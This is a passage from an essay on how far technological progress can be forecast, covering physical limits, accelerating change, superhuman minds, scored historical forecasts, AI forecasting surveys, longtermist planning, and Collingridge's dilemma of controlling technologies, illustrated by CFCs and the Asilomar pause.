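Popper's argument therefore shows at most that nobody can describe a radically new idea in full before someone has it, so any forecast that depends on the details of such an idea is unreliable. Forecasters can still predict that someone will solve a problem, that a known idea will spread, or roughly how much a large field will produce. They can be wrong about any of these, but for ordinary reasons, and better evidence could reduce the errors.

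### Prediction from physical limits

Another kind of forecast uses physics to set an upper limit on what a technology could do. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, and as far as physicists know, no signal can go faster. A message from London to Sydney and back would take about 0.08 seconds even if it went straight through the Earth. If this law is right, no communication network in 500 years will send that message faster, though nobody knows what those networks will look like.

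The steam engine provides a more useful example. By the 1850s, physicists who had developed Carnot's ideas could calculate the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side) / (temperature of the hot side)

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvins), the limit is about 19 percent. Watt's engines of the 1770s turned only about 2 percent of the coal's energy into work, so engineers could still improve on them about ninefold at those temperatures. They could also see from the formula that hotter steam would raise the limit, to about 65 percent at 600 °C. Power stations have since developed largely by using hotter steam and gas. Someone who knew the formula in 1855 could have predicted this direction without knowing what a gas turbine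 was.

Such a limit may apply to only one way of doing something. A fuel cell turns chemical energy directly into electricity, so the limit on heat engines doesn't apply to it. Similarly, a Victorian chemist could have correctly calculated how much energy a kilogram of fuel releases when burned, but would have been wrong to treat that as the limit for all fuel. Fission gets nearly three million times as much heat from a kilogram of uranium-235 as burning gets from a kilogram of coal. It obeys the conservation laws but uses a source of energy that the chemist did not know about.

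People have often mistaken the lack of a known method for a law of nature. The philosopher Auguste Comte held that astronomers could never learn much about the stars beyond their positions. Within decades, the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours, let them work out what stars are made of. The Technium recounts that Clarke thought this mistake more forgivable than that of the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that human flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already available. Comte could not have known about the spectroscope, but no physical law supported his limit either. A limit is trustworthy when it follows from a well-tested law and covers every method, as the speed of light does, but the lack of a known method is little evidence of what will be impossible in the distant future.

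Even a sound limit may be too far from current technology to help with prediction. A telephone company cannot use the speed of light to predict next year's prices. Limits are most informative about technologies already close to them, because further progress will be small or will have to come from a different method.

### The argument from speed

A different argument, from an essay by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, is that some technologies make conditions unstable and unpredictable because they keep speeding up. Older inventions such as the telephone and the car changed quickly for a time and then settled down. According to the essay, computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology keep accelerating because each helps to develop its own next generation.

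Suppose forecasters can foresee a fixed amount of change, which now takes twenty years to happen. If the pace of change doubles, the same amount takes ten years, so they can see only half as far ahead. The middle column of the table shows what happens if their skill stays the same. The last column shows what happens if they learn to foresee 50 percent more change each time the pace doubles.

| Pace of change | Years ahead with constant skill | Years ahead with improving skill |
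|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 | 20 |
| Twice as fast | 10 | 15 |
| Four times | 5 | 11 |
| Eight times | 2.5 | 8.4 |

If people's skill at forecasting doubled whenever the pace of technological progress doubled, they could always see twenty years ahead. Under hyperbolic growth, the pace doubles at ever shorter intervals, so no steady improvement in skill could keep up, and the period people could foresee would shrink towards zero as a definite date approached. This is one argument for a singularity in the sense of a horizon beyond which people cannot predict.

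Whether exponential growth makes the future harder to predict depends on how one measures change. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year adds twice as much output per year after 35 years, so the pace of change has doubled if measured in dollars of new output but is constant if measured in doublings of output. Doublings are the better measure for compounding errors. A forecaster who is wrong about the growth rate by one percentage point will miss the size of an economy a century later by the same factor whether the forecast starts in 1900 or 2000. Exponential growth alone therefore does not make this kind of forecast harder; that would require the growth rate itself to rise.

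Computer chips are the essay's main example of acceleration, but Moore's law kept a fairly steady pace after 1975, so a forecast of ten doublings covered about twenty years both early and late in the trend. The argument is stronger for a future in which the rate jumps. If AI made all research ten times faster, as in one of Ord's cases, people who could once forecast twenty years ahead could forecast only two.

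Predicting technology two years ahead might still be enough if people could also act faster, because planning depends on how far ahead they can predict relative to how long their projects take. A five-year forecast is too short for a power station that takes ten years to plan and build, but long enough if better tools cut that time to three. Faster change also lets forecasters find out sooner whether they were right, so they can learn from more mistakes in a career. The speedup will be uneven, because software projects can accelerate far more than school systems, courts or the training of surgeons. The argument from speed is therefore most worrying when technology accelerates but the institutions that have to respond do not.

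The essay does not treat acceleration as certain. It suggests that ageing populations may tire of new gadgets and that religious or political groups may resist new technology, and says progress will probably be much slower than optimists think. This is plausible for consumer products but less reassuring for military or industrial technology, where rivals may feel forced to adopt what their own citizens dislike. Resistance would not necessarily make either kind of technology easier to predict, because forecasters would have to judge when the resistance will come and how strong it will be.

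### The argument from superior minds

Good's 1965 article on the intelligence explosion defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good focused mainly on the explosion and made several predictions about its effects. In 1993, Vinge drew the stronger conclusion that people could not foresee events once such minds were in charge. He reported that science fiction writers had begun to feel as if a wall blocked their view of the future.

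The reasoning resembles MacIntyre's. If a weak chess player could predict every move a champion would make, the weak player could play those moves and be as good as the champion. So a clearly weaker player cannot predict all the champion's moves. Similarly, people cannot predict in detail every invention of a machine that is better than they are at inventing things, because they could then make those inventions themselves.

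But the same skill that makes the champion's moves hard to predict makes it easy for the weak player to predict who will win. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent. A spectator who barely knows the rules can forecast the result from the ratings.

This reply works well only if the spectator knows who is stronger, which usually takes a record of past games. In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol expected to beat the program AlphaGo by 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. AlphaGo had played few public games, so Lee had little evidence of its strength. The first machine to surpass people at some task may have no useful record.

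The spectator also has to know what the players want. A champion playing a young child may lose on purpose, and greater skill then makes the loss more certain. In chess the aim is usually clear, and the rules fix the possible moves and what counts as winning. If we don't know an agent's aims, we can infer from its skill only that it will probably achieve them. Some philosophers, including Bostrom, argue that agents with very different aims would still seek similar means, such as money, energy and computing power. If so, people could predict some of a superior mind's behaviour without knowing its aims, though not what it would finally do with those means.

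Physical limits and slow tasks would also constrain even a very intelligent machine. It could not send a signal faster than light, and it could not learn in an afternoon how a drug affects people over five years unless it found some substitute for the trial. Vinge's image of a wall therefore seems too strong, because people could still predict some outcomes, limits and delays. But experts would no longer be able to look at what a laboratory is trying and judge whether it will succeed, which they do fairly well today. That loss could be serious even if the broad results remained predictable.

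### Technological maturity

If physics limits what technology can do, the far future might be easier to predict than the period before it. In a hypothetical state called technological maturity, people or their successors would have nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. Bostrom has conjectured that if research never effectively stops, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide.

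The endpoint of technological progress could be more predictable than the path to it. People fill in a crossword in different orders, and nobody can predict which clue a given person will solve tenth, but if the puzzle has only one solution, all the finished grids are the same. Similarly, the path of technology depends on who meets whom, which research gets funded, and accidents such as a broken thermometer. If technological maturity is possible, its capabilities depend on the laws of nature, which do not change with the order of discovery.

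Some features of a mature civilisation are easy to calculate. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly twenty trillion times as much power as the world now uses. At 2 percent growth a year, energy use would reach that level in about 1,500 years. A civilisation that got its power from the Sun could not use more, whatever machines it had. It might find other sources, but the laws of thermodynamics would limit what it got from those as well. By contrast, nobody can say with any confidence how people will produce most of their electricity in 2150.

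Rescher argues that a perfect technology would let people do everything that is possible for them, but they would need a complete science to know what is possible. Nobody can therefore fully describe technological maturity today, and a society that seemed to have reached it could not rule out further discoveries. Its progress might have stopped because nothing was left to find, or because its researchers were not able to find more. The limits people calculate now are provisional for the same reason, though some are much better supported than others.

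Physics permits an enormous number of ways to arrange matter, and knowing the basic laws is not enough to tell which arrangements cure a disease or make a good computer. A researcher could know every law that governs proteins and still need a vast search to find a useful protein. We can therefore use present-day physics to predict the energy and speed available to a mature technology better than we can predict most of its products.

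Even a complete list of future capabilities would not show how people would use them. Two technologically mature societies could have the same tools and use them in opposite ways, much as two countries with the same knowledge of nuclear physics can build power stations or bombs. A society might also never reach maturity, because a war could end research or a shrinking population could let it fade away, as in Jones's model. The endpoint is more predictable than the path only if the path leads to it, and even then we cannot work out from physics when it would be reached.

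## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Popper's argument does not rule out forecasts that do not depend on describing a new idea, and price forecasts are the simplest of these. A forecaster can estimate what the next generation of solar panels will cost without knowing how they will work. Price forecasts are also easy to score, because they consist of a number and a date.

### Forecasts of cost

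Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past costs predict future ones. They collected cost records for 66 products, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each product, they used only the six years of data before a given date to predict costs up to 20 years after it. Repeating this for every possible date produced 6,391 forecasts to check.

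Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by the product's average percentage (the drift), plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever that leaves it. An ordinary trend line assumes that costs soon return to the trend after a bad year. In a random walk they have no tendency to return, so the shocks accumulate. If h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the model predicts

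average squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The error is measured on the logarithm of the cost, in multiples of the product's usual yearly shock. The h in the bracket comes from shocks after the forecast, and the h²/m comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that compounds every year. A forecast based on five past changes has a typical error of about 1.5 yearly shocks after one year, 8 after ten and 14 after twenty. With 33 past changes, the typical error after twenty years is only about 6.

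The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to the tendency of good years to follow good years, and added a correction for it.

From 1980 to 2013, the price of solar panels fell by about 10 percent a year, to $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the usual yearly shock was about 15 percent. Applying the corrected method to those numbers and the 33 years of past changes gives the figures below, in 2013 dollars.

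| Year | Middle forecast per watt | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.24 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

The method gives about a 5 percent chance that solar panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt, much less than the middle forecast but still inside the forecast range. A range this wide is of little help in setting a factory's budget, but a government in 2013 could have used it to conclude that panels would very probably get cheaper.

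The main weakness of the test is its choice of products. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 because their costs had not clearly fallen, which they could know only from the full record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out, and expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Products that failed early are also unlikely to have long price records.

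### Wright's law and the growth of solar power

Moore's law relates progress to time. Under Wright's law, an older rule that the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, progress depends on production experience, and the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half. When total production grows exponentially, the doublings come at regular intervals, so Wright's law gives the same forecast as a steady trend over time.

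The two rules have therefore been hard to tell apart. A 2013 test by Béla Nagy and colleagues, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found Wright's law slightly more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule overestimates a cost, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two rules therefore adds little support to a forecast.

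The rules have different policy implications. If Wright's law describes the cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them, but if costs simply fall with time, its purchases don't affect the price. Records in which production rises over time can't show which rule is right.

Forecasts of how much solar power people would use did worse than forecasts of its cost. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond compared a simple extrapolation with a scenario from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. The extrapolation put solar at 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. The agency's scenario, meant to be favourable to renewables, put solar panels at 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. The extrapolation was far too high, since solar supplied about 7 percent of electricity in 2024 and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people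 use. But solar's share of electricity had been doubling about every three years, and a little over one more doubling would take it past the agency's figure, probably two decades early.

The agency's figure was a scenario rather than a prediction. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Market share also cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot grow exponentially indefinitely.

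### Forecasts of events and inventions

Many forecasts cover whether something will exist but not what it will cost. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 such forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as true if someone in any country had built and tested the system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

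Kott and Perconti's results seem to contradict an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which they cite. It found that only 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 percent of those further ahead. Different scoring rules probably explain most of the gap. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if it missed the year of the event by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length. If someone predicted in 1995 that a robot scout would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the robot existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the robot appeared before the middle of 2012. Forecasters therefore seem much better at predicting what people will build than when they will build it.

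Kott and Perconti describe two other studies of forecasts made about thirty years ahead. Richard Albright checked forecasts made in 1967 for 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981, half of events that would happen and half of events that would not.

| Study | What the forecasts covered | Years ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | Information technology in warfare (38 forecasts) | 20–30 | 87% |
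| Kott and Perconti | Weapons, vehicles and armour (43) | 20–30 | 65% |
| Albright | Computers and communications | 33 | about 80% |
| Albright | All other fields | 33 | under 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Mental health care (18) | 30 | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events, by date | 1–10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events, by date | 11 or more | 14% |

The mental health result is less impressive than it looks. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 18 predictions would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

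The military study has larger problems. Its forecasters often wrote that a system was possible if research went well, and Kott and Perconti turned such statements into flat predictions. The graders had to guess what vague phrases meant, and they graded the forecasts about two years before the deadline. Most seriously, the study did not count important technologies that appeared but that none of the five sources had mentioned. Kott and Perconti themselves say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one.

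Another danger is that people remember forecasters who turned out to be right. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this by asking the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explained on his blog, Cold Takes, that the three were the leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century and were famous for their fiction, not for successful predictions. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) covered only their non-fiction and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

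That is a reasonable verdict on three writers, but it is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Scoring their predictions also took a lot of judgement. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to see callers, study documents and read passages from books. But AT&T was already exhibiting a video telephone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York, so seeing callers was much easier to predict than the rest.

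### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser ran into such problems with forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He drew heavily on a review of published forecasts by Mullins, a co-author of the Fye study, and reported that he could learn little of value from these forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. The information needed to check the precise ones was sometimes missing, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

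The lack of stated confidence matters because a hit rate alone cannot show whether a forecaster is any good. If an analyst gives each of ten unlikely events a 20 percent chance and two happen, the analyst judged the odds well despite a hit rate of only 20 percent. Another analyst might score 90 percent by making obvious predictions, such as that cars will still have wheels. To compare the two, a reviewer needs the probabilities they gave and a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change or extending the latest trend.

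Few old forecasts allow this comparison, so the test of cost data is especially useful despite its selected sample. Anyone can see the rule that produced each of its forecasts and apply it to another product. The scored lists of inventions support a weaker conclusion, that informed people can often name technologies that will exist in twenty or thirty years. The lists don't show how much skill this takes or what share of the important technologies these people miss.

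### Predictions about AI

Newer surveys of AI forecasters avoid some of these faults by asking for numerical answers and repeating the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute began one in June 2025 with AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

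The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey round that opened on 20 April 2026, and one of the survey's questions already has a partial answer. Forecasters predicted the longest software task that any AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four fifths of the gain the median expert expected by December, less than three weeks after the round opened.

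Some of that speed may reflect when METR tested the model rather than when Anthropic built it. Still, a record can only rise, so the forecasts are very unlikely to look too high after the remaining seven months.

The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the survey in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. Nobody can score their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) yet. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If most of the panel come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

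According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, well-known individual forecasters tended to move their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier again. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but when a whole group reverses direction twice in three years, its latest date deserves a wide margin of error.

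The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By May 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI systems were close to the combined forecast of all users on the forecasting site Metaculus, but still well behind its professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several papers that claim AI has already caught up, because they tested AI on questions whose answers were already known, and the AI may have had access to some of those answers. Cowen's prediction still looks closer than Silver's. If AI becomes better than people at forecasting, it could partly make up for faster progress making the future harder to predict.

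### The surprise in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of a sudden change in pace. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading AI models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made news by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By early December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder considers this unprecedented in the history of science.

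Mathematicians close to the events could not forecast far ahead either. On 22 September Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that none of them could predict where they would be in even three months. Two weeks later OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. One result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the hypothesis itself.

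These reactions are weaker evidence than scored forecasts, because stunned people are more likely to write in than others. Expectations could also be too high. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI got its 372 results by trying about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9 percent. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. The two sets of problems were different, but anyone who applied the earlier rate to the new set would have expected about 1,800 results.

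### Whether speed or distance causes the errors

If fast progress makes the future unpredictable, forecasts should be worse for technologies that improve quickly. Farmer and Lafond's data partly support this, since products whose costs fell faster also had larger yearly shocks. On their fitted line, the typical shock is about 10 percent for a product whose cost falls by 10 percent a year and about 40 percent for one whose cost falls by 40 percent a year. Even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly, ten years of independent shocks produce a typical error of a factor of 1.4 for the slower product and 3.5 for the faster one.

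But the faster product's cost also falls far more over those ten years, by a factor of about 150, compared with less than 3 for the slower one. A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 3.5 about the faster product still knows that it will become much cheaper.

In the scored lists, Albright found that people forecast information technology better than weapons or vehicles, even though it improved faster, as did Kott and Perconti. Albright suggested that the long trend towards cheaper and more capable computers was already visible in 1967. The scoring also helped the information technology forecasts, because a prediction that a device will exist by 2020 still counts as correct if the device arrives early.

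A steady rate therefore seems to matter more than a slow one, and most of the rates in the cost data were fairly steady. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts got better when they used more years of past data. They show this for up to 16 years, and found much the same for up to 35, though only five products had records long enough for that. If progress had kept speeding up, the older data would have misled them. At the longest horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, when acceleration would have made them fall faster. (Over longer periods, other studies have found that computers improved super-exponentially.)

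In that record, errors grew mainly with the forecast horizon, but the AI forecasts failed within weeks or months, too soon for the horizon to explain. They failed because the rate of progress changed, as happens when a new method starts to work across a whole field. The evidence so far supports a limited version of the claim. A jump in the pace of progress can make even a short forecast badly wrong, but fast progress at a steady rate usually does not. Someone who expects many such jumps has good reason to distrust long forecasts, but still needs evidence that the jumps will happen.

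### Plans for the far future

None of these records extends beyond a few decades. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, knew of no collection of forecasts more than a century ahead that anyone could use to measure accuracy. Tarsney asked how long an effect would have to last for longtermism to hold, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future.

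The paper's main example compares two ways to spend $1 million. One pays for public health in poor countries and yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately assumed a tiny effect for the second option. All of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could surely raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

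How much this is worth depends on what Tarsney calls nullifying events, which end the difference the money made. Civilisation might be destroyed later, or another intelligent species might have taken its place if it had died out. The same two possibilities apply to more ordinary plans. A government that blocks a dangerous invention achieves nothing lasting if a later government allows it, or if nobody would have built it anyway.

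Let r be the chance of a nullifying event per year. The probability that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt), which falls by half about every 0.7/r years. If people stay on Earth and each year of civilisation is worth v, the plan's expected value is roughly

(rise in the chance of survival) × v / r

If people settle other stars, v grows with the volume of space they occupy, so a long-lasting difference becomes far more valuable. The table gives the value of the survival plan as a multiple of the health plan's.

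| Chance of a nullifying event per year | If people stay on Earth | If they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

With space settlement, the survival plan is the better choice if r is below about 1 in 7,400. Without space settlement, r must be below about 1 in 83 million, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. Under less cautious assumptions, where $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion and the future Earth held a hundred times as much value as today's, an r of 0.6 percent a year would be low enough.

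Nobody knows r, and averaging over the possibilities favours the survival plan. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people settle the stars and that r is as low as 1 in a million would make the survival plan worth 47 times as much as the health plan. Tarsney warns that the case for longtermism may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Many people think it is fanatical to base decisions on such probabilities, even if the arithmetic is right.

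Tarsney suspects that ignorance, rather than lack of power, limits people's influence on the far future. An ordinary person who knew the true chances of every outcome of every possible action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

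## The argument that control comes too late

Ignorance may also limit people's influence over nearer technologies, because they tend to have the most power over a technology when they know the least about it. The British technology scholar David Collingridge argued this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that people can control a technology in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling find that researchers often cite this dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, which includes advice on escaping it.

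The car was one of the cases he studied. In 1900 a city could have set rules for exhaust fumes with little disruption, but it had no reason to. By the 1950s, when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog of Los Angeles to cars, people had arranged the city around driving.

The argument has four premises:

- While a technology is new, people can change or stop it cheaply.
- While it is new, nobody can know enough about its harms to justify doing so.
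- The harms become known only through wide use.
- Once a technology is in wide use, changing it is costly and slow.

Even if all four are true, control can still succeed. There may be a period when people know enough and change is still feasible, and a difficult change may still be worth making. The conclusion that control always comes too late requires a further claim, that people never learn enough before change becomes prohibitively difficult. Collingridge claimed only that control is "difficult, and not rarely impossible". *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, which quotes these words, denies that the problem is a true dilemma.

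### How a technology becomes entrenched

A technology is entrenched when it is hard to change because much else depends on it. One cause is increasing returns to adoption, where each new user makes the technology more attractive to the next. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David described how this happened with the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model in which small early accidents decide which of two competing technologies takes over.

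In a simplified version, people buy one of two plugs, A or B, one buyer at a time. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer values their preferred plug at $100 and the other at $60. Every earlier buyer of a plug adds $1 to its value, because more places will have a socket for it.

At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls as if by coin tosses. But once A is 41 buyers ahead, its lead is worth $41, which is more than the $40 by which B's fans prefer B. From then on, everyone buys A. One plug or the other gets this far ahead after about 1,700 buyers on average. Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted that one plug would win, but nobody could have predicted which.

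Suppose researchers discover that plug A causes fires. At the start, a tax of just over $40 on A would have persuaded even its fans to buy B. When A is 1,000 buyers ahead, the tax has to exceed $1,040. But that is the tax needed to persuade buyers who choose separately. If a government made everybody switch together, the sockets would change to match, and A's fans would lose only the extra $40 that A is worth to them and the price of any equipment they had to replace. Coordinated control can therefore cost much less than the behaviour of individual buyers suggests.

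QWERTY is good evidence that a standard can last for more than a century, but it does little to show that people get stuck with a much worse one. David relied on reports that August Dvorak's layout from the 1930s was far faster. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed that the tests behind those reports were weak, and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in the best-known test.

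Entrenchment has other causes, such as factories not yet paid off and companies that lobby to protect their sales. Genus and Stirling describe how forecasts can also contribute, through what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume that demand will grow and build extra capacity to be safe. Consumers then use the extra supply, which seems to confirm the forecast.

### How faster change could make control harder

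Acceleration is supposed to make all this worse by shortening the time between a technology's first use and its entrenchment. Control arrives in time if

years until the harm is known + years to make a rule < years until entrenchment

Suppose researchers need eight years to establish a technology's harm, lawmakers need another four to pass a rule, and the technology takes 20 years to become entrenched. The rule comes eight years before entrenchment. If technologies become entrenched twice as fast while research and lawmaking take as long as before, the rule comes two years too late. If they become entrenched four times as fast, it comes seven years too late.

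Some technologies spread faster than their predecessors. Telephones took about 70 years from Alexander Graham Bell's patent to reach half of American households, while smartphones took about six years from the first iPhone to reach half of American adults. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every house, whereas smartphones could use existing networks. But a technology can be widely adopted without being entrenched. People replace their phones every few years, so a safety rule for new phones would reach nearly all users within a decade. A similar rule for new power stations could take forty years to reach nearly all of them.

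Rapid adoption can also expose rare harms sooner if they develop quickly, though more people get hurt. If a product injures one user in 100,000 each year, 10,000 users will suffer about one injury in ten years, and nobody will notice a pattern. Ten million users will suffer about a hundred in the first year. Rapid adoption is much less help in detecting a cancer that takes twenty years to develop. The argument from acceleration is therefore strongest for technologies that spread quickly, do their damage slowly and leave something long-lived behind.

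### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) stay in the atmosphere long after they are released. They began as a safer replacement for the gases in 1920s refrigerators, which were poisonous or flammable. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and colleagues, working for General Motors, found that CFCs were neither. Manufacturers later put them into air conditioners, foam and spray cans, and by 1974 the world was making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main kinds a year.

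For over forty years nobody had a reason to suspect that CFCs were harmful, since they hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock detected traces of them in the air over the Atlantic with a very sensitive instrument he had invented, but he saw no danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, because nothing lower down destroys them, and that ultraviolet light breaks them apart there. Each chlorine atom this releases can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

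So far the case fits the dilemma well. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why the knowledge came so late. Even a very new technology usually does harm in familiar ways that experts can foresee, such as through smoke or toxic waste. Nobody had known that a harmless gas could destroy ozone. Parson concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm is a better predictor of delay and conflict than a new technology.

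Governments were slow to act on CFCs, though acting was not always expensive. More than half of American CFCs went into spray cans, whose makers could switch to other propellants or simple pumps. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder because no good substitute was ready. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and soon tightened the limits. Rich countries had almost completely stopped making CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

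Several things made CFCs easier to phase out. A small number of companies made nearly all of them, so governments could regulate factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators. The largest producers expected to sell the substitutes. Owners could keep an old refrigerator until it wore out. A refrigerator cools no better when the neighbours use the same gas, so CFCs had little of the increasing returns that protected plug A. The treaty also let its members speed up existing cuts without ratifying a new agreement each time.

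The damage to the ozone layer has been harder to reverse than the use of CFCs. The main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years, and the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Parson warns that letting control catch up later counts as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay. The world was partly lucky with CFCs. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone about a hundred times as effectively as chlorine. If industry had chosen bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole could have appeared everywhere in the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

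### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists acted much earlier on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria could copy these combined genes. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might live in the human gut.

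They had no evidence that these experiments had harmed anyone or would do so. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The think tank ORF Middle East notes that the conference influenced the US National Institutes of Health's 1976 rules and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

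The pause required little sacrifice because so little depended on the technique. Few laboratories could use it, public agencies paid for most of those laboratories, and nobody sold a product. Parson adds that the researchers belonged to a small, closely connected community, which made it easier to agree.

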